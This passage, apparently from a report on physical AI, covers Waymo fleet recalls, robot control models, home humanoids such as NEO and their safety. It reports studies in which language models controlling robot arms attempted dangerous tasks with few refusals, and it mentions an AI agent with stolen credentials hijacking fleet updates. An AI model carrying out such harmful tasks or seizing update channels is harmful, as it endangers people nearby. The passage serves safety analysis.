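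Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm. The company could stop offering rides immediately, but clearing the cars from the streets took much longer. The city cautions that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and most of that day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo. The city is more concerned about a larger fleet in a larger disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the same concern about an earthquake, flood or fire. Such a disaster could also cut the phone network and leave the cars without remote help.

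### Rare faults in large fleets

Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so a driver with the same weakness would have such a crash once in roughly 12 to 118 lifetimes. If a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, had the fault, it would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Even at the lowest estimated rate, the fleet would drive 208 million miles in a year and have about an 87 percent chance of at least one such crash (1 − e^−2.08).

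A fleet whose cars share a weakness may still be safer per mile than human drivers, whose many different weaknesses may add up to more crashes. A shared weakness causes the most trouble when something triggers it in many cars at once. Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck on any given evening. If the causes are independent, about eight cars get stuck each evening, and the number almost never exceeds 20. If a single cause stops all 829 on one evening in a hundred, the average is the same, but hundreds of streets are blocked on that evening. The trigger for Cruise's fault, a person on the ground in front of a car, affected one car, whereas the power cut affected hundreds within hours.

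Repairs spread through a fleet in the same way as faults, whereas at best a few other drivers hear about a human driver's mistake. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded Texas road. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered up to 3,791 cars. According to NHTSA's recall file, on the day of the incident Waymo began changing its cars' maps and operating rules to restrict where they could drive in bad weather.

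An update can also introduce a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo release from August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The new predictions sometimes triggered an older feature, which moved the car out of the way when it was blocking a bus, while the car was waiting correctly behind a school bus. The car then drove past while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Many owners of ordinary cars, by contrast, never bring them in for a recall repair.

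A company can distribute an update much faster than it can establish that the update solves the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that federal investigators began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's school bus correction had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo also updated its software for construction zones in June 2026 and returned to freeways nine days later, according to NHTSA. By late November, California had barred its cars from freeways after more of them entered construction zones, and Waymo had stopped using freeways across the country (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The later incidents may have a different cause.

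None of these recalls involved an attack, but an attacker, or an AI agent with stolen credentials, could cause far more harm by taking control of a fleet's updates than by breaking into a single car. The fleet operator has already built a way to change every machine it owns, so the attacker would not have to reach each one separately, as attackers had to do with each town's equipment at the Minnesota waterworks.

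### When a machine shouldn't stop

Cruise changed its software to keep a car still in a situation where the old version had moved it, but after the power cut Waymo changed its software so that its cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Stopping is a good default because a stationary car doesn't run anyone over, but a stopped car can block an ambulance or an escape route. The right response depends on what else is happening nearby, which a car in difficulty may not be able to assess well.

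Delivery robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. About 5,000 carry meals and groceries in the United States, mostly along sidewalks at little more than walking pace. A two-tonne car at 25 miles an hour has a thousand times as much kinetic energy as a 50-kilogram robot at 5 miles an hour, so the robot can do far less damage, but it can still knock someone over or damage property. In March 2026, delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago.

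In June 2026 a delivery robot in Arizona failed to leave the scene of a police operation. A robot that stands still is harmless on most sidewalks, but during a police operation it can get in the way, and someone may have to approach it to move it. An emergency command to leave the area would help if the robot could find a safe way out and only authorized people could give the command. Otherwise, anyone could use it to disrupt deliveries.

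### Why driving is a special case

Waymo's record shows that software can move heavy machines among the public while causing fewer injuries than human drivers, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. This result doesn't automatically extend to robots that do other jobs. A car has to avoid touching anything except the road, so it can usually respond to uncertainty by slowing down and leaving more space. A robot that washes dishes or fits parts in a factory can't keep its distance, because its job requires touching things. A dishwashing robot, for example, has to grip a wet plate hard enough to hold it without breaking it.

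Driving is also unusually orderly. Roads have lanes, signals and published rules, and a car's software controls little more than steering and speed, while a robot hand alone may have a dozen or more joints. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, which gave Waymo and IIHS a baseline for comparison. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often people drop a pan or trap a child's finger in a door, so it will be harder to tell whether a household robot is safer than the person it replaces.

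Lessons from operating a driverless fleet apply to other robots more easily than driving skill does. Any company that runs thousands of robots on one program will face shared faults, overloaded remote staff and updates that may not work. Waymo has the advantage of owning all its cars and knowing which software each one runs, which companies that sell home robots may lack. A two-legged robot that loses power may also fall on someone, whereas a car stays on its wheels.

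## General-purpose AI models that drive robots

Several companies are trying to make robots as versatile as chatbots by controlling them with general-purpose AI models. A chatbot can help with cooking, law and plumbing without any change to its software. Waymo's software, by contrast, can drive a car but couldn't clear a table, and most robots are even more specialised. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, the large majority of industrial robots either follow a script or are controlled remotely by a person.

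If general-purpose AI models can drive robots well, every advance in chatbots might also be an advance in robots. The boundary between digital and physical AI would then offer little protection. So far, language models have helped robots a great deal with planning and navigation, but much less with handling objects.

### From words to movements

The first systems to control robots with general-purpose AI used a language model only to plan. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. When asked to clean up a spill, its language model could list steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and it had learned from text that a placemat makes a poor rag. But it couldn't see the room, and separate software had to carry out each step.

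In July 2023, Google DeepMind combined planning and movement in a single model, RT-2. Its researchers started with a model that had learned to answer questions about pictures from huge amounts of web text and images, then trained it further on recordings of robots at work. They wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which set how far the gripper should move and turn and how wide it should open. The model could predict these numbers in the same way as it predicted words. They called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, meaning a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

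RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which hadn't learned from the web. When the researchers asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock. But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web, such as how to swing a hammer. It could only apply the motions in the robot recordings to new things.

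### Clearing a table

Newer systems divide the work between a slow part that plans and a fast part that moves. Suppose someone tells a robot to clear a table that holds a plate, a half-full glass and a paper napkin:

1. Cameras photograph the table. A planning model takes the pictures and the instruction and writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the glass".
2. An action model takes this step, the latest pictures and the current positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a short sequence of movements, which engineers call an action chunk.
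3. Small controllers in the joints run the motors and correct them against position sensors, in a control loop like the one that fills the water tank.
4. The cameras take new pictures, and the action model outputs the next chunk. When the planning model judges that the glass is in the sink, it writes the next step.

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and for controlling movement. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans and talks to people, while Gemini Robotics 2 turns pictures and language into motor commands. *π0.5* (2025), from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, introduced a single network that does both. It writes the next step as text, then outputs one second of movement as 50 sets of joint commands.

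The fast part needs its speed because objects fall quickly. A glass dropped from table height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, the fast part sends 200 commands a second, or about 80 before the glass lands. The planner runs only seven to nine times a second, so it could respond about three times in that period. A later version, Helix 02, adds a third layer that runs a thousand times a second to keep the robot balanced.

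A mistake can enter at any of these points, and the later layers may carry it out perfectly. If the planning model mistakes a child's drawing for a used napkin, it may write "put the paper in the bin", and nothing in that instruction would reveal the mistake to the action model. Information can also get lost between the layers. "Pick up the glass" doesn't mention that the glass is half full, so the action model has to detect this from the pictures or it may spill the water. Figure's planner passes on numbers instead of a sentence. The numbers can carry more detail, but a supervisor can't read them to find out what the robot is about to do.

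Even when the plan is right, the robot's fingers may close a centimetre too high, and the planning model then has to detect that the glass never reached the sink. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that, in Google DeepMind's own tests, ER 2 was 91.3 percent accurate at identifying when an action should end. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, more than twice the time the glass takes to fall. It also placed a task's progress in the correct one of five bands, from barely begun to nearly finished, 57.4 percent of the time.

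DeepMind's results for the action model varied widely with the hand and the task:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
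| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Pick and place various objects | 74.2% |

The light bulb example shows how much harder a small change can make a task. The robot can remove a bulb just by holding it and turning, but to fit one it also has to line up the thread, and a small error at the start makes all the turning useless. Google DeepMind released a newer model on 10 November 2026, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

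### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot that has cleared one table a thousand times may fail at a table in another home. Physical Intelligence considers this a harder problem than agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. It tested its π0.5 model in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Performance improved as the company added more homes to that data, and with about 100 homes the model performed almost as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

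In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published the results of a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots do three chores in them. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that Figure had already trained the model on each chore in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new.

The rules were strict. As Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains, the robot got no credit for partly finished work, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot also had time limits, such as three minutes for each towel. 新浪科技's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results by chore:

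| Chore | Successful trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

Toys have the lowest success rate, though the robot may handle each toy more reliably than each towel. If each toy had the same independent chance of success, a 40 percent chance of collecting 14 in a row would require about 94 percent per toy (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4). The same calculation gives about 89 percent per towel. Small error rates compound over a long chore, so the robot can do most individual movements well and still fail at most long chores.

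Figure also trained a comparison model on the same examples of the three chores but without Index, its collection of videos of people doing ordinary activities. This model succeeded in only 9 percent of trials, or 8.3 percent according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. The models were otherwise identical, and the evaluators didn't know which one they were watching, so the comparison is good evidence that the videos helped. However, the figures come from the company and, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, haven't been peer-reviewed.

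The result provides little evidence about whether progress in language models carries over to robots, because Helix 2.5 started from random settings and learned from Index. Helix 02 had started from a model that could already interpret pictures and language. For Helix 2.5, Figure did use the method behind language models, which is to train on a vast record of human behaviour before teaching a particular task. In a separate experiment, Figure doubled the Index data three times, and each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the next movement by a predictable amount. Nobody has shown that the number of chores a robot completes will increase as predictably.

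Two people from other robotics companies responded to the 56 percent result within days, 新浪科技 reports. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics argued that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. His own company reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments. If that rate held, the robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 percent of the time, well above Figure's 62 percent for towels. However, the two companies used different robots, cloth and rules. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further and argued that the results prove Figure's approach can't generalise, because a robot that generalises should work every time.

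Ensslen's standard is sensible for a product but too strict as a definition, since a rise from 9 to 56 percent in homes the robot had never entered must reflect something it could transfer. Figure's totals also count running out of time and having to be stopped by someone as the same kind of failure, although a robot that needs stopping may cause harm in a way that a half-folded towel does not.

### Language models at the controls

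Researchers have also had ordinary language models control robots without training them on robot data. In October 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind the shop that Luna runs, published Butter-Bench. Butter-Bench gave language models a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and lidar, and asked them to help deliver butter around an office. The models had to find the right package, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, and wait for confirmation that someone had taken it. Driving was simple, so the test mainly measured judgement.

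The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of the tasks on average, while people using the same robot averaged 95 percent. Google's specialised robot-planning model at the time did worse than its general one, an early sign that extra robotics training might matter less than a model's general quality. Developers have since replaced every model in that test.

Anthropic's robot dog experiment shows how quickly such results can become outdated. In August 2025, the company split eight researchers who weren't robotics experts into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team took about half as long and was the only one to make substantial progress towards making the robot fetch the ball automatically. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting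 to the robot.

Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes, the team with Claude had taken 181, and Opus 4.7 took under 10. Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so in this case general progress clearly did carry over to robotics.

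The skills that carried over were mostly programming skills. The manufacturer had already worked out how to make the robot dog walk, much as the engineers at the waterworks had already worked out how to pump water, so Claude only had to write code that used the existing walking functions. Claude got the dog behind the ball but couldn't get it to push the ball accurately to its target, which required seeing where the ball had gone, working out how the last push had caused the error, and adjusting the next one. The human teams' programs had failed at this too, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

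Models now go beyond writing programs for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, can specify the positions to which a robot's gripper should move. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, and Understanding Robots describes the result after five attempts as astonishingly good. Nvidia then tested Astra in RoboLab-120, a set of simulated handling tasks. In unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), the main results were:

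| System | Success | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuing coding session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per successful task |
| Astra giving direct commands | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per response and $1.96 per success |
| Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per response |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per response |

A general model with no robot training more than doubled the success rate of π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had built for robots. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard had 51 percent, but Nvidia didn't run it in the same test. A simulated world can pause for 18.6 seconds while the model computes, but a real robot that took that long would be too late to catch a slipping glass.

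Results like these led OpenAI to close its separate robotics team and move the researchers into its general research groups, a change it described as a commitment to robots. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University takes the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. He still expects robots to need small, specialised onboard models that work without a network connection. OpenAI and Shi could both be right if a model like Astra planned the work and a small local model controlled the robot's movements, which is roughly how Gemini Robotics already works.

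A larger test in November 2026 supports that division. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered it through a warehouse without moving any packages. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 trials. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. When they did put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

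Some of this weakness lies in the software between the model and the robot. Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI-controlled robots, asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve gave it tools for adjusting speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in 10 of 10 and typically took 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gain in speed is large, so a robot's abilities can improve sharply between model releases.

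### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once ran MIT's AI laboratory, thinks the problem with hands is more fundamental. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that human skill depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person who normally took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match took roughly four times as long with numb fingertips, even though they could still see the match.

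Brooks notes that neural networks learned to recognise speech and pictures only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and images. No comparable tradition exists for recording touch, and a video of someone folding a shirt shows where the fingers are but not how hard they press. He therefore expects that companies can spend billions on such videos without producing a dexterous robot.

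The dishwasher and the light bulb fit his argument well. With Helix 2.5, a robot that had learned largely from videos made beds in strangers' homes, but this doesn't count strongly against his argument because cloth tolerates errors in grip force. A robot can grip a duvet twice as hard as necessary without damaging it, but the same error would break a wine glass. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a simulated dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

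Precise work with simple grippers is a better counterexample. Google DeepMind's model inserted parts correctly in 89.6 percent of trials, and the shape of a part can guide it into place even when the robot feels little. Robot makers have also begun to add touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip sensors and palm cameras that let its robot pick out single pills. If the sensors work as well as Figure claims, they support Brooks's view that touch matters but weaken his prediction. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates for its main demonstration and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

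Clumsiness protects people less than Brooks's argument might suggest. A robot that can't screw in a light bulb can still push a pan off a stove, block a door or switch off a machine. Clumsiness also causes accidents, so better hands would prevent some harms and make others possible.

### What robots agree to do

Traditional robot safety is mostly about collisions and moving parts. A robot that follows spoken instructions can also hurt somebody by doing exactly what it was asked. Google DeepMind created the ASIMOV benchmark in 2025 to test whether models recognise such cases. Its researchers used hospital injury reports and pictures from robots' cameras to generate undesirable situations, and asked models which actions were acceptable. A question might be whether to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

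The models agreed with people's judgements in up to 84.3 percent of cases. They did best when given a written set of rules, a "constitution", that the researchers had generated from the same kinds of data. Even at best, about one answer in six was wrong. That error rate doesn't apply to all of a robot's decisions at home, since most carry no risk, but the benchmark covers the cases that matter most. The benchmark also measures a model's answers, which may differ from what the robot does. A September 2025 update added video.

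In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (International Journal of Social Robotics, 2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked language models to judge tasks that someone might give a robot, some of them plainly harmful or illegal. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously hurt someone. Several accepted taking away a person's wheelchair or walking stick, which may look like tidying up in a list of household tasks. No robot carried out the tasks, and the models are now old, so the study alone can't establish how current systems behave.

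Researchers have since found that safeguards that work in a chat window can fail when the same model controls a robot. Robocurve ran 300 trials with real robot arms and plain requests for dangerous tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of its 100 tasks, refused none and succeeded 62 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 tasks. MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model from the Allen Institute for AI, attempted all of its tasks.

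All 20 of Claude's refusals were in the one type of task that imitated violence against a person. The victim was a doll, so going ahead wasn't necessarily a moral mistake. The other four types of task involved real danger, and neither Astra nor Claude refused any of them. Many attempts failed because of clumsiness or overheating motors, so better hardware would have let the models complete more of the dangerous tasks.

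### Why refusals don't carry over easily

Chatbots learn when to refuse from examples whose wording reveals the harm, such as a request for help with a crime. The wording of an instruction to a robot often reveals nothing harmful. "Move the cup to the left" is usually a safe instruction, but following it could injure a toddler if the cup is at the left edge of a table and the child is sitting below. To refuse at the right time, the model has to recognise the danger from camera images, predict what the movement will cause and connect that prediction with a rule it learned mostly from text. A model that has learned the rule may therefore still fail to apply it.

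Dividing the work between layers makes this harder. The planning model may have information about the whole task, but the action model receives only the current step. "Pick up the knife" could be a step in making dinner or in hurting someone. The action model has little basis for distinguishing the two and doesn't check for signs of harm. Some action models output only movements, so they couldn't refuse in words even if they detected the danger.

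Further training may also weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training a chatbot on harmless examples could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Recordings of robots at work almost all show robots doing what someone asked, so a similar effect is plausible when a model is trained on them. This effect can't explain Astra's record, since Astra had no special robot training.

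Teaching robots to refuse more requests would make them less useful. A kitchen robot has to handle knives and hot pans, and a nursing robot has to move people's wheelchairs. Whether a robot should do these things depends on who asked, who is nearby and what happens next. A chatbot can consider a request before it replies, but a robot may have to reconsider halfway through a movement, for example if a child runs into the kitchen. Stopping can also be dangerous, such as when the robot is holding a pan of boiling water.

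Companies therefore add protections that don't depend on the model's judgement of a request. Webtekno's *Google, Robotlar İçin Yeni Yapay Zekâ Modelini Duyurdu* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 detects when someone comes too close and puts the robot into a safe posture. Engineers can also limit the speed and force of the joints in the low-level controllers, where a mistaken plan can't change the limits. These measures prevent many injuries from collisions. They do less to prevent harm from tasks that need little force, such as handing someone the wrong medicine, which a robot can do without exceeding any limit.

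## Humanoid robots in homes

A robot must be in someone's home to hand them the wrong medicine, and very few homes have a humanoid robot yet. The best-known humanoid built for homes is NEO, made by 1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

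### A place on a waiting list

1X began taking pre-orders on 28 October 2025. Each customer paid a $200 deposit, which under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) buys a place on a waiting list for an invitation to purchase, with no promised date. Customers can get the money back until two weeks after the invitation arrives. In April 2026, when it started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, 1X (2026) announced that customers had bought the first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, in five days, though they had only paid deposits. Ten thousand deposits come to $2 million, while 10,000 robots would cost $200 million, so most of the buying decisions are still to come.

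1X promised American deliveries in 2026, but its first robots went to its own laboratory and to internal testing in homes. Employees had priority for the units from the first weeks, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised that it would reach homes before the end of the year. That autumn, the Swedish business site Dagens PS noted in passing that there was no confirmation that deliveries had begun (*Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*). The number of paying customers with a NEO at home was therefore unconfirmed in late 2026 and may well have been zero.

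Some people in San Francisco have had a humanoid in the house through a cleaning service. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes Tau Robotics, which charges $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid. A visiting robot is a smaller worry than one that stays, because its cameras leave with it.

### What NEO can do alone

According to The Robot Report, 1X said at the launch that NEO would be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day, and that each software update would add more functions. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that any job longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot by itself. The advertised chores, such as folding laundry and emptying the dishwasher, take much longer, and Notebookcheck warns that people may end up doing some of them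 remotely.

A Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO completed no tasks on its own, because a person in a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did. It still took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Since a person was controlling it, these problems came from the robot's body or the difficulty of controlling it through a headset, not from an AI model's poor judgement.

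The software has improved since. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a model that it said would let NEO attempt any request, including ones with unfamiliar objects. Given a task, the model generates a short video of the task being done, then converts the video into movements. In 1X's demonstrations, NEO scrubbed a plate, opened sliding doors and ironed a shirt, but it had trouble pouring. SMARTmania reports that the model needed 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. At that rate, a two-minute job takes nearly five minutes of computing, an acceptable delay for chores such as laundry.

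Børnich has said that NEO would do most tasks without help by late 2026, though not very well at first. No independent test has confirmed this yet. Figure's robots succeeded just over half the time at three chores in homes they had never entered before, which gives some idea of what a good result would look like.

### A stranger at the controls

For tasks NEO can't do, 1X offers teleoperation through a service called Expert Mode, in which an employee in the United States controls the robot remotely. The owner chooses a time and a task in advance, then has to approve the connection by voice or on a phone when the session is due to start. Lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session. The employee sees through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level, hears through the robot's microphones, and moves its arms and hands by moving their own.

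1X promises to blur people in the picture, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot may never enter. SMARTmania points out that both protections have gaps, because blurring a face leaves the letters on the table readable, and a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't clean it. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which an owner who gives up more data gets a more useful robot.

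He has a commercial reason to want the data. Each session with an employee also helps train the AI model, which can learn more from a variety of homes than from a factory. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build customer profiles, and that owners "can always opt out".

The Roomba robot vacuum is a useful precedent because it shows that private images from a home robot can leak even when the people filmed had agreed to be recorded. In 2020, development versions of one model photographed consenting testers' homes to train its software. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of them shared images in private social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer and the labelling company both said that this broke their contracts.

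Remote help is also expensive to provide. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 people working 40-hour weeks with no gaps between sessions. The company hopes to reach a rate of 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. At the same usage, the first year's customers alone would need 2,500 people. Waymo's remote staff only have to answer occasional questions, and they still fell behind during the San Francisco power cut. 1X has to make its robots more independent or ration the help.

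While the employee is operating the robot, though, they can see that a child has walked in, or that the owner is asking for something cruel or illegal, and can refuse. A networked pump has no such check. When software takes over a chore, the household no longer has a stranger in the home, but it also loses that person's judgement.

### How hard it can hit

The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the 30-kilogram robot carries ½ × 30 × 1.4², or about 29 joules, when walking. A three-kilogram bag of flour has the same energy after falling one metre. A 70-kilogram adult walking at the same speed carries about 69 joules and lacks NEO's cushioning. A bump from a walking NEO should therefore be milder than one from a walking person.

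The product page also gives a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. At that speed NEO would have 577 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 20 times as much. Household tasks don't require running, and a software limit can prevent it, but the limit protects people only as long as the software works and nobody has changed it.

The robot's hands can move faster than its legs, at up to 8 metres per second. The harm a blow does depends on the arm's effective mass. If that is one kilogram, the blow carries 32 joules, slightly more than the whole robot carries when walking, and delivers them to a much smaller area.

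Slow pressure is a separate danger. One arm can hold 18 pounds, a little over 8 kilograms, so it can push with at least 80 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits steady pressure on the face to 65 newtons. The robot can also lift 154 pounds, presumably with help from its legs and back, which takes nearly 700 newtons. The 2025 model's grip seems to have been weaker. Dominikowski (2025), in *Humanoid home robot tested*, reports that it could vacuum but couldn't crack a walnut. By July 2026, 1X had shown new hands with touch sensors and better control of force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could do everyday chores.

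1X has tried to remove the danger through design. It covers the joints so that they can't trap a finger, and it moves the limbs with light tendons instead of heavy gears. The company also reports a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash tests that combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. A score of 250 corresponds to an average of about 49 times the acceleration of gravity for 15 milliseconds. American crash rules allow up to 700 over that interval for a dummy of an average man, so 250 is reassuring for an adult's head. However, the specification list doesn't describe the collision on which the score is based, and the score doesn't account for a cut, a crushed hand or a fall downstairs.

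These calculations also leave out what the robot is holding. A full kettle weighs under three kilograms, which one arm can easily lift, and boiling water scalds even if the robot is moving slowly. Børnich told reporters that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and 1X is blocking cooking at first. But the robot's hands can evidently hold an iron, since the January demonstration included an ironed shirt, which suggests that the restriction on hot objects is a rule the company chose.

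### Why switching it off can hurt someone

Cutting the power to a standing two-legged robot can make it fall, although for most machines it is the safest thing to do in an emergency. The robot stays upright through a control loop that constantly senses its tilt and adjusts its motors, and without power, those adjustments stop. If NEO were a straight pole leaning one degree, its lean would grow to about 20 degrees in roughly one and a quarter seconds.

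A falling robot has far more kinetic energy than a walking one. If we again treat the robot as a uniform pole, its centre of mass drops 84 centimetres, which releases about 247 joules, and its head hits the floor at 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly. NEO's joints are backdrivable, meaning they move easily when someone pushes against them. This makes its arms gentler, but it would also let unpowered legs fold unless something locked them. An adult could probably step aside or even catch the robot, but a crawling baby couldn't do either.

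SlashGear describes a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its remote operator had disconnected. If so, the robot couldn't respond safely on its own to a lost connection, and lost connections will be common in homes with ordinary Wi-Fi. Unexpected obstacles can also make a robot fail. Robots learn many of their movements in simulation, and Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares such robots to a blind gymnast who performs a practised routine perfectly until a kerb, a wall or a small child is in the way.

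A better emergency stop would make the robot crouch or sit down before cutting the power. But crouching depends on the balance software, the sensors and the motors, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone pressed the button. A fall may do less harm than a thrashing arm, but a robot frozen at the top of the stairs with a person below is better left standing.

### The lawsuit against Figure

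In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had fired him that September because he kept raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, he had warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure replied that it had fired him for poor performance, called his allegations falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court.

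The complaint is one side's account, from a dismissed employee with an interest in making a strong case, and Figure has an equally clear interest in denying it. The claim about force is at least physically plausible, because Figure's humanoid at the time weighed about 70 kilograms, more than twice as much as NEO, and a strong arm swinging a hard object can break bone. Whether a robot would ever move that way in normal use is a separate question. Impact measurements from the company's own tests would be far better evidence than either side's description of them.

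Injury records can't yet show whether humanoids are safe in homes either. Suppose 1,000 humanoids worked in homes for a year and hurt nobody. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries a year per 1,000 robots. At that rate, a million robots would injure about 3,000 people a year. Probably well under 1,000 humanoids work in homes today, so even a record with no injuries wouldn't rule out a fairly dangerous product.

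### What the body adds

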